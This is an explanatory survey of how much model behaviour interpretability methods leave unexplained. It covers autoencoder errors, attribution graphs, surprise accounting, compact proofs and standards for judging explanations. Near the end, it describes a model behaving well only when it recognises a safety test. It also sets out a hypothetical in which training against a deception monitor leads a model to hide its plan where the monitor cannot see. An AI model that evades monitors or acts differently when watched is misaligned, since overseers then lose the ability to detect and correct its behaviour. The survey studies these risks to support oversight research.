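An autoencoder's errors can change a model's output more than random errors of the same size. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (2024), Gurnee replaced signals in GPT-2 small's residual stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance from the original. Over 2 million tokens, the KL divergence from the model's normal output was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large with the reconstruction as with the random point, depending on the layer. Shortening the original signal to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect, so shrinkage did not cause the gap. The gap also remained when Gurnee changed the signal at only one token. For the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

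Autoencoders may systematically lose information that matters. Gurnee also suggested that the random errors may have been an unfair comparison, since a network may ignore many directions. Suppose its signals use only 500 of 1,000 dimensions. A random change then puts half of its squared length into dimensions that have no effect. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so an error of the same size confined to the 500 active dimensions would increase it about twice as much for that reason alone.

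Two follow-up studies support this objection. According to Engels and colleagues, they found that the gap disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real signals. An autoencoder's errors therefore do more damage than arbitrary changes of the same size, but apparently no more than realistic ones. A commenter on Gurnee's post took the original result as tentative evidence for autoencoders, because errors along the directions a network uses should do more damage than errors in arbitrary directions. Gurnee replied that this would make every reconstruction unusually harmful, but many were about as harmful as a random change and others were far worse.

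### Restoring features after removing the errors

Restoration experiments give more direct evidence of what information the errors contain. In one set, Gemma 2 2B had to choose the right verb after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls". The explanation was a circuit of autoencoder features, with each layer's error added as an extra component called an error node. The experimenters used only prompts on which the model strongly preferred the right verb, so that small denominators would not distort the scores.

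Researchers replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word with their averages in every layer except the final two, which lowered the normalized faithfulness score to 0.13. To test whether the errors mattered mainly because the network used them to compute later features, they kept the errors ablated and restored some of those features to their normal values. Restoring the roughly 25 most important features around layers 18 and 19 brought the score back to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the type of ablation.

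The experimenters had expected a single feature for plural subjects to be enough, but it was not. Still, much of the errors' influence seems to pass through features that later autoencoders capture. The network may build a feature over several layers, with unfinished versions counting as error until a later layer completes it.

Removing the errors might instead disrupt later layers by giving them abnormal inputs. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because replacing an error with its value on a prompt with a different subject pushed the model toward the other verb form. The errors must therefore carry some information about the prompt. Repeating the experiment separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the errors would help show how much of the effect comes from features the autoencoders missed.

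### Curved features

Autoencoders look for straight directions, but a network may arrange some concepts along curves. Days of the week, for instance, would fit on a circle. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models.

Suppose a signal lies on a circle and an autoencoder can use only one feature at a time. With four evenly spaced directions, its average squared error is 18% of the signal's squared length. With eight it is 5%, and with 16 it is 1.3%, so each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter. On a curved eight-dimensional surface, the same reduction takes about 256 times as many features. Over the range of autoencoder sizes that people can train in practice, the error could appear to have a floor even if it would keep falling slowly as more features were added.

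*The Geometric Wall* (2026) attributes the floor to this kind of geometry. It covers 844 autoencoders from 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The curvature and dimension of the signals in each layer predicted how quickly the error fell as autoencoders grew, and a relationship fitted to one model also held for the other. Among layers with autoencoders of enough different sizes to estimate a floor, those with higher curvature and dimension tended to have a higher floor. This is a correlation across layers that also differ in other ways, and both models belong to the same family.

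Curved features might also cause an autoencoder to miss unrelated ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of allocating a fixed number of entries. An autoencoder can spend an additional entry on a rare feature it lacks or on a finer approximation of a common curve. Let the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and let the error on each curve fall as $m^{-\beta}$ when the autoencoder devotes $m$ entries to it. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of distinct features that an autoencoder with $N$ entries discovers grows only as

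$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, an autoencoder ten times as large finds only five times as many features. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million entries found only 3 million features because a single common curve took up so many of the entries.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in practice, and some of their evidence suggests it doesn't. When the artificial features varied in strength as well as position, as real ones probably do, the autoencoders stopped adding entries after about two per dimension. If many features in the Gemma 2 autoencoders were covering the same curve, one would also expect many to have nearly identical directions, but few did.

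If curvature does explain part of the error, that part may still be describable. "Position on a circle" briefly describes a signal, but a sum of a few fixed directions can't express that signal well. The error floor would then be a limit of one format for explanations.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs show such errors as part of the explanation. A graph traces how a model arrives at its next token on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built the graphs in *Circuit Tracing* by training cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features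 and an error of about 21.7%.

Replacing every MLP in the 18-layer model with the transcoder's predictions left the most likely next token unchanged on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original model was right and at most 80% confident.

For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the transcoder's exact error at each point and hold the attention patterns at their normal values. The corrected version reproduces the model's output perfectly, but this is not evidence that the features explain the output, because the corrections supply whatever the features miss. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation.

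Two scores measure how much a graph relies on them:

- **Completeness** is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or from the words of the prompt, instead of from error nodes. Inputs to influential nodes count for more.
- **Replacement** is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the words of the prompt without ending at an error node.

Replacement is the stricter score because gaps accumulate. If every node gets 20% of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.80. A chain of two such steps preserves 0.8², or 64%, of the influence, and a chain of four preserves 41%. Ameisen and colleagues give these scores for one example prompt:

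| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Path length probably accounts for most of the difference in replacement scores. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Combining those lengths with the completeness scores in the table predicts replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual scores.

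A complete graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it, and what they remove counts as error too. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, the trade-off was as follows:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

On unusual text, almost all the nodes can be error nodes. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show why Claude refused.

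The scores also miss some gaps. Because the method takes attention patterns as given, a graph can have few error nodes and still omit the main step. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model answers "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show why the model attended to that earlier word. The scores don't penalize vague or mistaken labels either. Ameisen and colleagues regard the gap between how people interpret features and what the features represent as another major source of error.

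Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku and got "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their rough judgment of how often the method succeeded, not of how much of the model's behavior they explained. Even in the successful cases, they write, their findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

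### Matching outputs by a different mechanism

A transcoder can have a small error and still work differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by making the same change to the internal signals of the model and of its corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The two had matched exactly on the original prompt, so comparing them there could not have revealed the difference.

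The features can also be unreliable. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when compute is limited, an autoencoder's reconstruction error can stop improving before runs with different random seeds learn the same features.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the AI company Goodfire, compares a transcoder with a mechanism that researchers had already partly worked out. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and applied it to the greater-than task. In the account by Hanna and colleagues, certain neurons promote years later than the start year and suppress earlier ones. The transcoder's most influential feature for one valid answer promoted large numbers in general, including 62 when the start year ended in 90. Another feature was active only for start years ending in 06 to 14. Goodfire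 selected the features using a single prompt with the start year 1711, which may explain why they suit that year. But many narrow features could together give the right answers without making the neurons' general comparison.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note, shows how this can happen even when the true mechanism is known. The layer to be explained outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two simple functions per input:

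$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. On random inputs, the transcoder learns almost exactly these functions. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detects this input and produces its whole output at once. The layer has no such mechanism and treats every input the same way. The transcoder learns the extra feature because training rewards it for using few features, and this one lets it use one feature instead of three for the repeated input.

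The output on the repeated input does not expose the problem. For example, suppose the transcoder's special feature adds the first three inputs, subtracts 2, and sends the result to all three outputs if it is positive.

| First three inputs | Layer's output | Special feature's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

The error is zero on the repeated input, but changing only the first number in that input affects one output of the layer and three outputs of the transcoder.

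Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match these responses as well as the outputs. The Jacobian, $J$, is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, and the training penalty is the squared difference between the two tables:

$$\lVert J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

In the toy model, this removed the memorized feature, although some of the others remained slightly distorted. Matching the layer's Jacobian exactly may not be desirable in a real network. If several concepts share the same neurons, the Jacobian includes side effects of that sharing, and the transcoder would have to reproduce them.

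## Behavior that has a cause but no short description

In Olah's toy model, the transcoder memorized an input that the layer handled by a general rule. But a network can also memorize cases itself, and a faithful explanation then has to include them. A network's logits contain no noise, so any part of its behavior that seems irreducible must be incompressible, meaning that it has a cause but no description much shorter than a list of the cases.

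### A worked example in bits

Suppose a network gives 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, half of them yes. Listing them takes 1,000 bits, one for each output. Now suppose that a rule which takes 100 bits to write down predicts 95% of them correctly. Someone who has the rule still needs to know where it fails. An efficient code uses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to record something that had probability $p$, so the average cost per output is

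$$0.05\,\log_2\frac{1}{0.05} + 0.95\,\log_2\frac{1}{0.95} = 0.286 \text{ bits}$$

or 286 bits for all 1,000. The rule and its failures together take 386 bits. There are two ways to continue from there:

| Description | Bits for rules and lists | Bits for what remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One rule, right 95% of the time | 100 | 286 | 386 |
| The same rule and a list of its 50 exceptions | 392 | 0 | 392 |
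| The same rule and a second one, right 98% of the time together | 160 | 141 | 301 |

The second rule takes 60 bits to state and saves 145, so it captures a pattern that the first rule does not. The list takes about as many bits as it saves (282 to pick out 50 outputs from 1,000, and up to 10 more to state that there are 50), so it explains nothing and only moves the same information from one column to the other.

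The two rules together leave 20 exceptions. These may be incompressible, or they may follow a short rule that nobody has found, just as the output of a hash function looks random but comes from a short program. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of every list.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, uses a similar sum to judge explanations of networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, an article from 2024, defines it as

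$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation relies on and that could have been different. The second measures how unexpected the behavior still is to someone who knows those facts.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves take the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs, although the gates look random.

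| What someone has noticed | Bits for the explanation | Bits for what remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

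Together, these facts make the bottom half the negation of the top half, and "A or not A" is always true. ARC built the circuit this way from a random top half, so it had no reason to expect a better explanation.

"Always TRUE" is a much shorter description of the outputs than 23 bits, but it doesn't mention the gates. The 23 bits describe why this circuit behaves as it does. Some behavior is easy to summarize from its outputs even though its mechanism is long and irregular.

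Surprise accounting can also show whether a lookup table adequately explains memorized facts. If an explanation based on how the network generalizes has a lower total surprise than the table, the table is a poor explanation. If no explanation has a lower total, ARC considers the table good enough.

### Networks with a few hundred parameters

ARC has since applied this standard to the very small trained networks in *AlgZoo*, a collection it released in January 2026. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that training used to select it. That number is at most the size of the weights in bits.

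The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters, compares two numbers, and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, four for comparing pairs of coefficients, and 22 for two pairs of coefficients that match to within one part in 2,048. The total plausibly equals the amount of optimization, because training probably had to make those two pairs nearly equal.

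The method was close to checking every case, which stops working as networks grow. In a deep network, listing the cases would soon take more bits than listing the weights. ARC thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Five of the larger network's 16 neurons track the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one recent number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy, but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one.

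ARC's working target is now the more modest one of estimating a network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as testing random inputs would with the same amount of computation. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described this as surprisingly difficult for networks of this size.

### Compact proofs

A proof is a stricter test of an explanation because it has to hold for every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the number one smaller, and copies whatever it attends to.

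Gross and colleagues prove a minimum for a network's accuracy over all possible inputs. Each proof combines a general argument that the result of a certain calculation on the weights can never exceed the network's true accuracy with a record of that calculation for one network. They measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Where the explanation doesn't cover part of the network, the proof has to assume that this part takes the values that lower accuracy the most, which is like an ablation with the worst possible replacement.

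Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, including these three:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers as one worst case | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

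The last column gives the number of free parameters still needed to describe the behavior fully, assuming the explanation's claims about structure are right. This number measures what the explanation leaves unexplained, and it shrinks as the proofs get shorter. Shorter proofs also give weaker guarantees, because they replace more of the network with a simplification that is not quite accurate.

Better understanding can improve the guarantee without lengthening the proof. The third strategy uses the finding that some components barely vary with one of their inputs, so it can treat their average and variation separately. Without that step, a proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9%. Among proofs that reduce the head's attention to a single pattern, the guarantee also tended to be higher for networks where that pattern was more dominant. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore values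 the method as a joint test of accuracy and simplicity.

### Small errors that compound

An explanation can give a weak guarantee even if it hasn't missed a mechanism. Suppose it ignores 10,000 small effects, each of which can move a logit difference up or down by 0.01. If the effects are independent, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 1. But a proof must cover the case where they all push the same way, for a total of 100. If the right answer's logit is 5 higher than the alternative's without these effects, the network will almost never fail, but the proof can't guarantee that it will answer correctly.

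Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a single-layer network, whose attention depends on a product of several matrices. Simplifying the whole product caused only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial. They call such errors structureless, and speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why they don't build up across layers.

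ARC concludes that proofs are unworkable for large networks because it is hard to prove that something has no structure. It prefers to assume that errors are unrelated until someone finds a connection, much as one might guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. For the network that finds the largest of four numbers, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But the estimates aren't guaranteed, and a hidden pattern in the errors would make them wrong. Noise substitution can help check for such a pattern.

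The assumption works well when the weights really are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates the average output of such networks from their weights more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of compute. Training introduces structure, so this may not carry over to trained networks.

### Modular addition

Some trained networks do compress well. In addition modulo 59, the numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 40 + 30 gives 11. A table of all 3,481 sums takes about 20,000 bits, while the rule fits on one line. Small transformers learn the task perfectly, and by 2023 researchers had worked out most of the mechanism. The network represents each number as an angle at each of a handful of frequencies. But nobody had explained how the MLP turned its inputs into its outputs. The available description was a record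 of its outputs for every pair of numbers, which amounts to a lookup table.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, replaced that table with a formula. Each of the MLP's 512 neurons has an angle $\phi$ at its input and almost exactly twice that angle at its output. Added together, the neurons approximate an integral, in the way that thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

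$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, $c$ is a possible answer, and $k$ is one of the frequencies. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum.

The actual error of this approximation is 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues could only prove an upper bound of 48% to 70% without running every input. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of the approximation. An excess of rectangles in one place partly offsets a shortage next to it, and they had no efficient way to calculate this effect. Even a bound of 70% shows some compression, since a proof with no insight into the MLP couldn't get below 100% in the same time.

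The formula also left some behavior unexplained that turned out to have a short description, so dismissing it as irregular detail would have been a mistake. The formula alone implies that the network's preference for the right answer nearly vanishes for certain differences between $a$ and $b$. Its implied logits accounted for 86% of the variance in the real ones, whereas a simpler formula without this weakness accounted for 98%. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, and that this second response supports the right answer exactly where the first one fails.

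The account holds for many retrained copies, but not all. In 100 of 151 networks, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. Those networks had 358 frequencies in total, and the approximation error was below 10% for 82% of them.

### Memorized facts

Recalling facts is at the other extreme. In a series of posts, researchers at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B names the sport that each of 1,500 athletes plays. They narrowed the lookup to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, but could not explain how those layers perform it.

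They argue that this failure was predictable. In a task of pure memorization, knowing some answers doesn't help with the others; knowing LeBron James's team, for example, doesn't tell you Donovan Mitchell's. If an intermediate signal represented a general property that helped determine the answer, people could use that property to predict new cases, and the task would not be pure memorization. One can still list a neuron's output for each athlete, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, but that list is a lookup table, and so would be a complete explanation of the network's answers.

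The table itself is small, since 1,500 answers with three sports to choose from take at most 2,377 bits. How 50,000 neurons store it is hard to describe. Training only has to find weights that together give the right answers, and many arrangements would do. Google DeepMind suggests that the arrangement might have some structure, with each neuron acting as a weak, independent predictor of the answer, but the researchers knew of no efficient way to search through such hypotheses.

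The argument follows from the definition of pure memorization, so how widely it applies depends on how much real behavior fits that definition. Matching athletes to their sports doesn't fit perfectly, because the last part of a name gives some information about the sport. Google DeepMind calls such tasks "memorisation with rules of thumb". English plurals are another example, since adding "s" usually works but a speaker has to memorize "children". As in the bits example, the best description is a rule and a list of exceptions.

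Researchers may be able to locate the list within the weights. Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature* reports that changing a network's weights in some directions affects its loss on very few examples, while changing them in other directions affects its loss on many. Memorized content lies mostly along the first kind of direction, and shared computation along the second. But general rules that seldom apply also lie along the first kind, so the method doesn't separate them from memorized facts.

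### Arithmetic by many rules

Ordinary arithmetic falls between modular addition and factual recall. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and three other language models complete prompts like "226 − 68 =". They found a circuit whose normalized faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four basic operations. For each operation, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to get the right answers.

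Most of these neurons follow a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. No single neuron determines the answer, but many of them each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the neurons to at least one type of pattern. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy, initially 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems.

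A description of this mechanism is much shorter than a table of answers but much longer than an algorithm. There are about 500,000 addition problems with whole-number answers up to 1,000, and a table of the answers would take about 5 million bits. If it took 20 bits to describe each neuron's pattern, describing the 3,200 neurons for addition would take 64,000 bits. "Add the two numbers" takes far fewer, but it describes only what the model gets right and doesn't explain how the model does it.

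The model's mistakes are harder to describe briefly. The problems it got wrong matched more patterns than the ones it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected fewer. But the matching neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. Predicting which problems the model will get wrong would apparently require knowing the strengths of many individual neurons.

Researchers may still find a shorter account. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of pattern themselves and acknowledge that the model's own abstractions may differ. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists several rival accounts, including one in which a geometric representation of numbers supports arithmetic and one in which rough and precise calculation use separate pathways. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out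 that rules of thumb and exact computation can coexist in one model.

ARC is more optimistic than Google DeepMind about explaining networks in full. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by the group's executive director, says it is very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of explanation. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human, as long as an algorithm can use it. Such an explanation could include a long list of memorized cases.

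### Dependence on the language

An obvious objection to measuring the length of a description is that it depends on the language. In a language with a one-letter name for the set of 50 exceptions in the worked example, specifying them would take only one letter.

The standard reply is a theorem about general-purpose programming languages. If $L_A(x)$ and $L_B(x)$ are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of $x$ in two such languages, then

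$$|L_A(x) - L_B(x)| \le c$$

The constant $c$ depends on the two languages but not on $x$, because a program in one language can always begin with a translator for the other. For large amounts of data, the choice of language therefore makes little difference. But the theorem doesn't help with small examples, because a translator might take thousands of bits, and adding the second rule in the worked example reduced the total by only 85 bits.

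More data can make up for this. If the same two rules held at the same rates for 100,000 outputs, the second would save 14,500 bits, and would be worth adding even in a language where it took 10,000 bits to write. The list of exceptions would grow to 5,000 entries, and a special name for the first 50 would not help with the rest. But for a closed set of facts, such as the sports of 1,500 athletes, there is no more data to collect. A researcher can then at least choose the language before looking at the exceptions, and count the definition of any new term as part of the description.

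Surprise accounting has the same weakness. Counting one bit for the fact that the final gate is an OR assumes that AND and OR were equally likely. ARC concedes that much of its accounting remains "somewhat ambiguous or informal". In the example with the gates, noticing the pattern of NOT gates lowered the total by only 0.08 bits, so a slightly different way of counting would have erased the reduction. The next step lowered the total by 84 bits, and almost any reasonable way of counting would still show a reduction there.

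## Standards for accepting an explanation

How much behavior an explanation may leave unexplained depends on what someone wants to claim or do with it. Researchers have defended at least four standards: the explanation must cover almost all of the behavior, come close to the best possible score, work well enough for its purpose, or make no claims beyond what its tests covered.

### Explaining almost everything

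The argument for requiring an explanation to account for nearly all of a model's behavior is that dangerous behavior can be rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one prompt in 10,000, and an explanation predicts ordinary behavior every time. Its predictions would be correct on 99.99% of prompts but would miss every dangerous response. At a million prompts a day, the model would produce about 100 of those responses daily.

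Testing on random prompts can easily miss such behavior. The chance that it never appears in $n$ prompts is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n$$

which is 37% for 10,000 prompts. It takes about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior even once. If a particular phrase triggers it, a random sample may never include that phrase.

Average scores can hide large gaps in an explanation. Bushnaq (2024) conjectured in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a sparse autoencoder might capture only half, or even a tenth, of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. This is plausible because a feature that is rarely active contributes little to an average.

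The main objection to the near-total standard is that nobody knows how to meet it for a large model. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out." He sees no realistic prospect of the robust guarantees some people want from interpretability.

A defender of the standard can reply that it applies only to claims that a model never does something. If no explanation can support such a claim, nobody should make one based on an explanation.

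The standard can also be less demanding than it sounds, because the unexplained part of a network matters only if it could produce the behavior. Suppose the explained part puts a forbidden token's logit 12 below the top one, and the unexplained part can change that gap by at most 5. The forbidden token can then never be the most probable, however much of the network is unexplained. Sampling could still produce it, since the worst-case gap of 7 makes it about 1/1,100 as probable as the top token. Reducing that ratio to one in a million would take a gap of about 14. A limit like the 5 in this example is difficult to prove. The compact proofs by Gross and colleagues rely on such limits, which were already very loose in some single-layer networks.

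One could rely on several imperfect checks instead of a guarantee. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, wrote that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if other techniques fill the gaps. Suppose a harmful plan uses one concept ten times, and a monitor has a 90% chance of detecting it each time. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all ten is one in ten billion. But if the concept is among the 10% that the monitor can't detect at all, it will miss all ten.

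### Signals that training puts to use

Misses might not be independent if training can use signals that an explanation omits. *Lurking in the Noise*, an essay on interpretability, illustrates this with a story about a biologist studying a dangerous bacterium. The biologist knows that the bacterium copies its DNA into RNA and uses the RNA to build proteins. This model accounts for 90% of the variation in how much protein each RNA molecule yields, and the other 10% looks like noise. None of the known proteins works above 40 °C, so the biologist heats the equipment to 40 °C to sterilize it.

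The bacterium survives and kills the biologist. One of its RNA molecules folds into a knot that opens in the heat, which lets the cell build protective proteins. RNA folding also caused the 10% of variation the biologist had dismissed. Evolution had acted on the whole bacterium, including the parts the biologist's model left out.

The essay first argues that neural network training, like evolution, adjusts everything that affects performance. For example, features that share dimensions interfere with one another, and training may favor arrangements in which the interference is useful. An analyst who treats the interference as noise would then miss part of the computation.

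That shows only that residue can have a function. Training may also leave many details arbitrary. For example, many different arrangements of neurons would store the same facts equally well. The essay offers an analogy but no experiments, and it overstates its case by treating every part of a sufficiently capable model as optimized to kill people. A commenter on the essay points out that even pathogens aren't optimized for that, since they need their hosts. But the general point that residue can have a function has some experimental support. In Gemma 2 2B, the errors of sparse autoencoders carried information about whether a subject was singular or plural, and the model used this information to choose the verb form.

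The second argument concerns training a model against an interpretability tool. Suppose developers find a feature that is active when a model plans to deceive someone, and they penalize the model whenever a monitor detects that feature. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer planning deception or by representing the plan in a way the monitor doesn't detect. If deception still earns a reward, training favors the second option. The unexplained residue would then contain the plan the monitor was supposed to find, even if the residue were only 1% of the signal.

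This argument is stronger because it identifies a specific way training can push behavior into the part of the model the tool doesn't explain, although experiments would have to show how often this happens. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the tool out of training and using it only to check the trained model. The essay accepts that imperfect interpretability is useful for this, but warns that a clean result still leaves the unexplained part unchecked. Repeatedly retraining a model until it passes also creates some of the same pressure, even if the training penalty never includes the tool.

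### Coming close to a ceiling

Judging an explanation against the most that any explanation could predict seems fairer than demanding near-total coverage, at least where some variation is unpredictable. Sampled text has such variation, and so does a family of retrained networks.

The standard makes little difference for a circuit meant to explain one network's logits, because the ceiling is 100%. One could instead compare the circuit with the best explanation of the same length, which would allow for detail that has no short description. But the best short explanation is usually unknown, so in practice the circuit is compared with the best one found so far.

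Scoring a circuit against the best known circuit of its size makes the score depend on other people's searches. Suppose a circuit of 26 heads recovers 87% of the logit difference and the best known circuit of that size recovers 89%. The first circuit then scores about 98%. If someone later finds a circuit of the same size that recovers 97%, the first circuit's score drops to about 90%, even though the circuit hasn't changed.

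A researcher could also lower the ceiling by restricting the inputs an explanation may use. An explanation of the indirect-object task that takes only the sentence template as input can't predict anything that depends on the names, so it might reach its ceiling while explaining very little. Fixing the permitted inputs before measuring the ceiling prevents researchers from choosing them to make the result look better, but the inputs may still be inadequate for the explanation's purpose.

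### Good enough for a purpose

In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), the philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan argue that only relevant details improve an explanation. They reject the view, which critics have attributed to defenders of mechanistic explanation in biology, that more detail is always better. They also argue that relevance depends on the contrast to be explained. By this standard, an explanation of why GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" needs the components that affect that difference. Components that only make a name more likely than "the" help explain a different contrast.

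On this view, an explanation that omits relevant components is still incomplete, but the omission may not matter for a given use. The indirect-object circuit would be good enough for some purposes and not for others:

| Purpose | What the explanation must not miss | How the indirect-object circuit does |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Anything that often changes the answer on the expected prompts | Well on ordinary prompts, since it agrees with the model on 99.5% of those the model gets right |
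| Editing | Components that would compensate for the edit, and side effects of the edit | Partly, since it includes backup heads, but removing some combinations of heads affects the circuit and the model very differently |
| Debugging | The cause of the particular failure | Poorly, since it agrees with the model on only 15.2% of the prompts the model gets wrong |
| Assurance | Anything that could produce the forbidden behavior | Poorly, since searches keep finding prompts on which it differs greatly from the model |

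The unexplained 13% is the same in every row. An explanation used for prediction can have the wrong mechanism, as long as it gives the right outputs on the prompts people will use. Editing requires knowledge of causes, and debugging may require an accurate account of a failure too rare to affect the average score.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) makes the fullest case for this standard. Its main example is a test of Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's usual safety tests, the model's rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. Researchers at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal signals that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted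 that direction, the rate rose to about 8%.

The researchers learned something important about the model while understanding very little of how it worked, but their interpretation depends on the part they didn't understand. Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is hard to verify that this kind of intervention has revealed hidden behavior rather than caused new behavior as a side effect. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would be a useful control. If that also raised the rate to 8%, the result would provide little evidence about recognizing tests.

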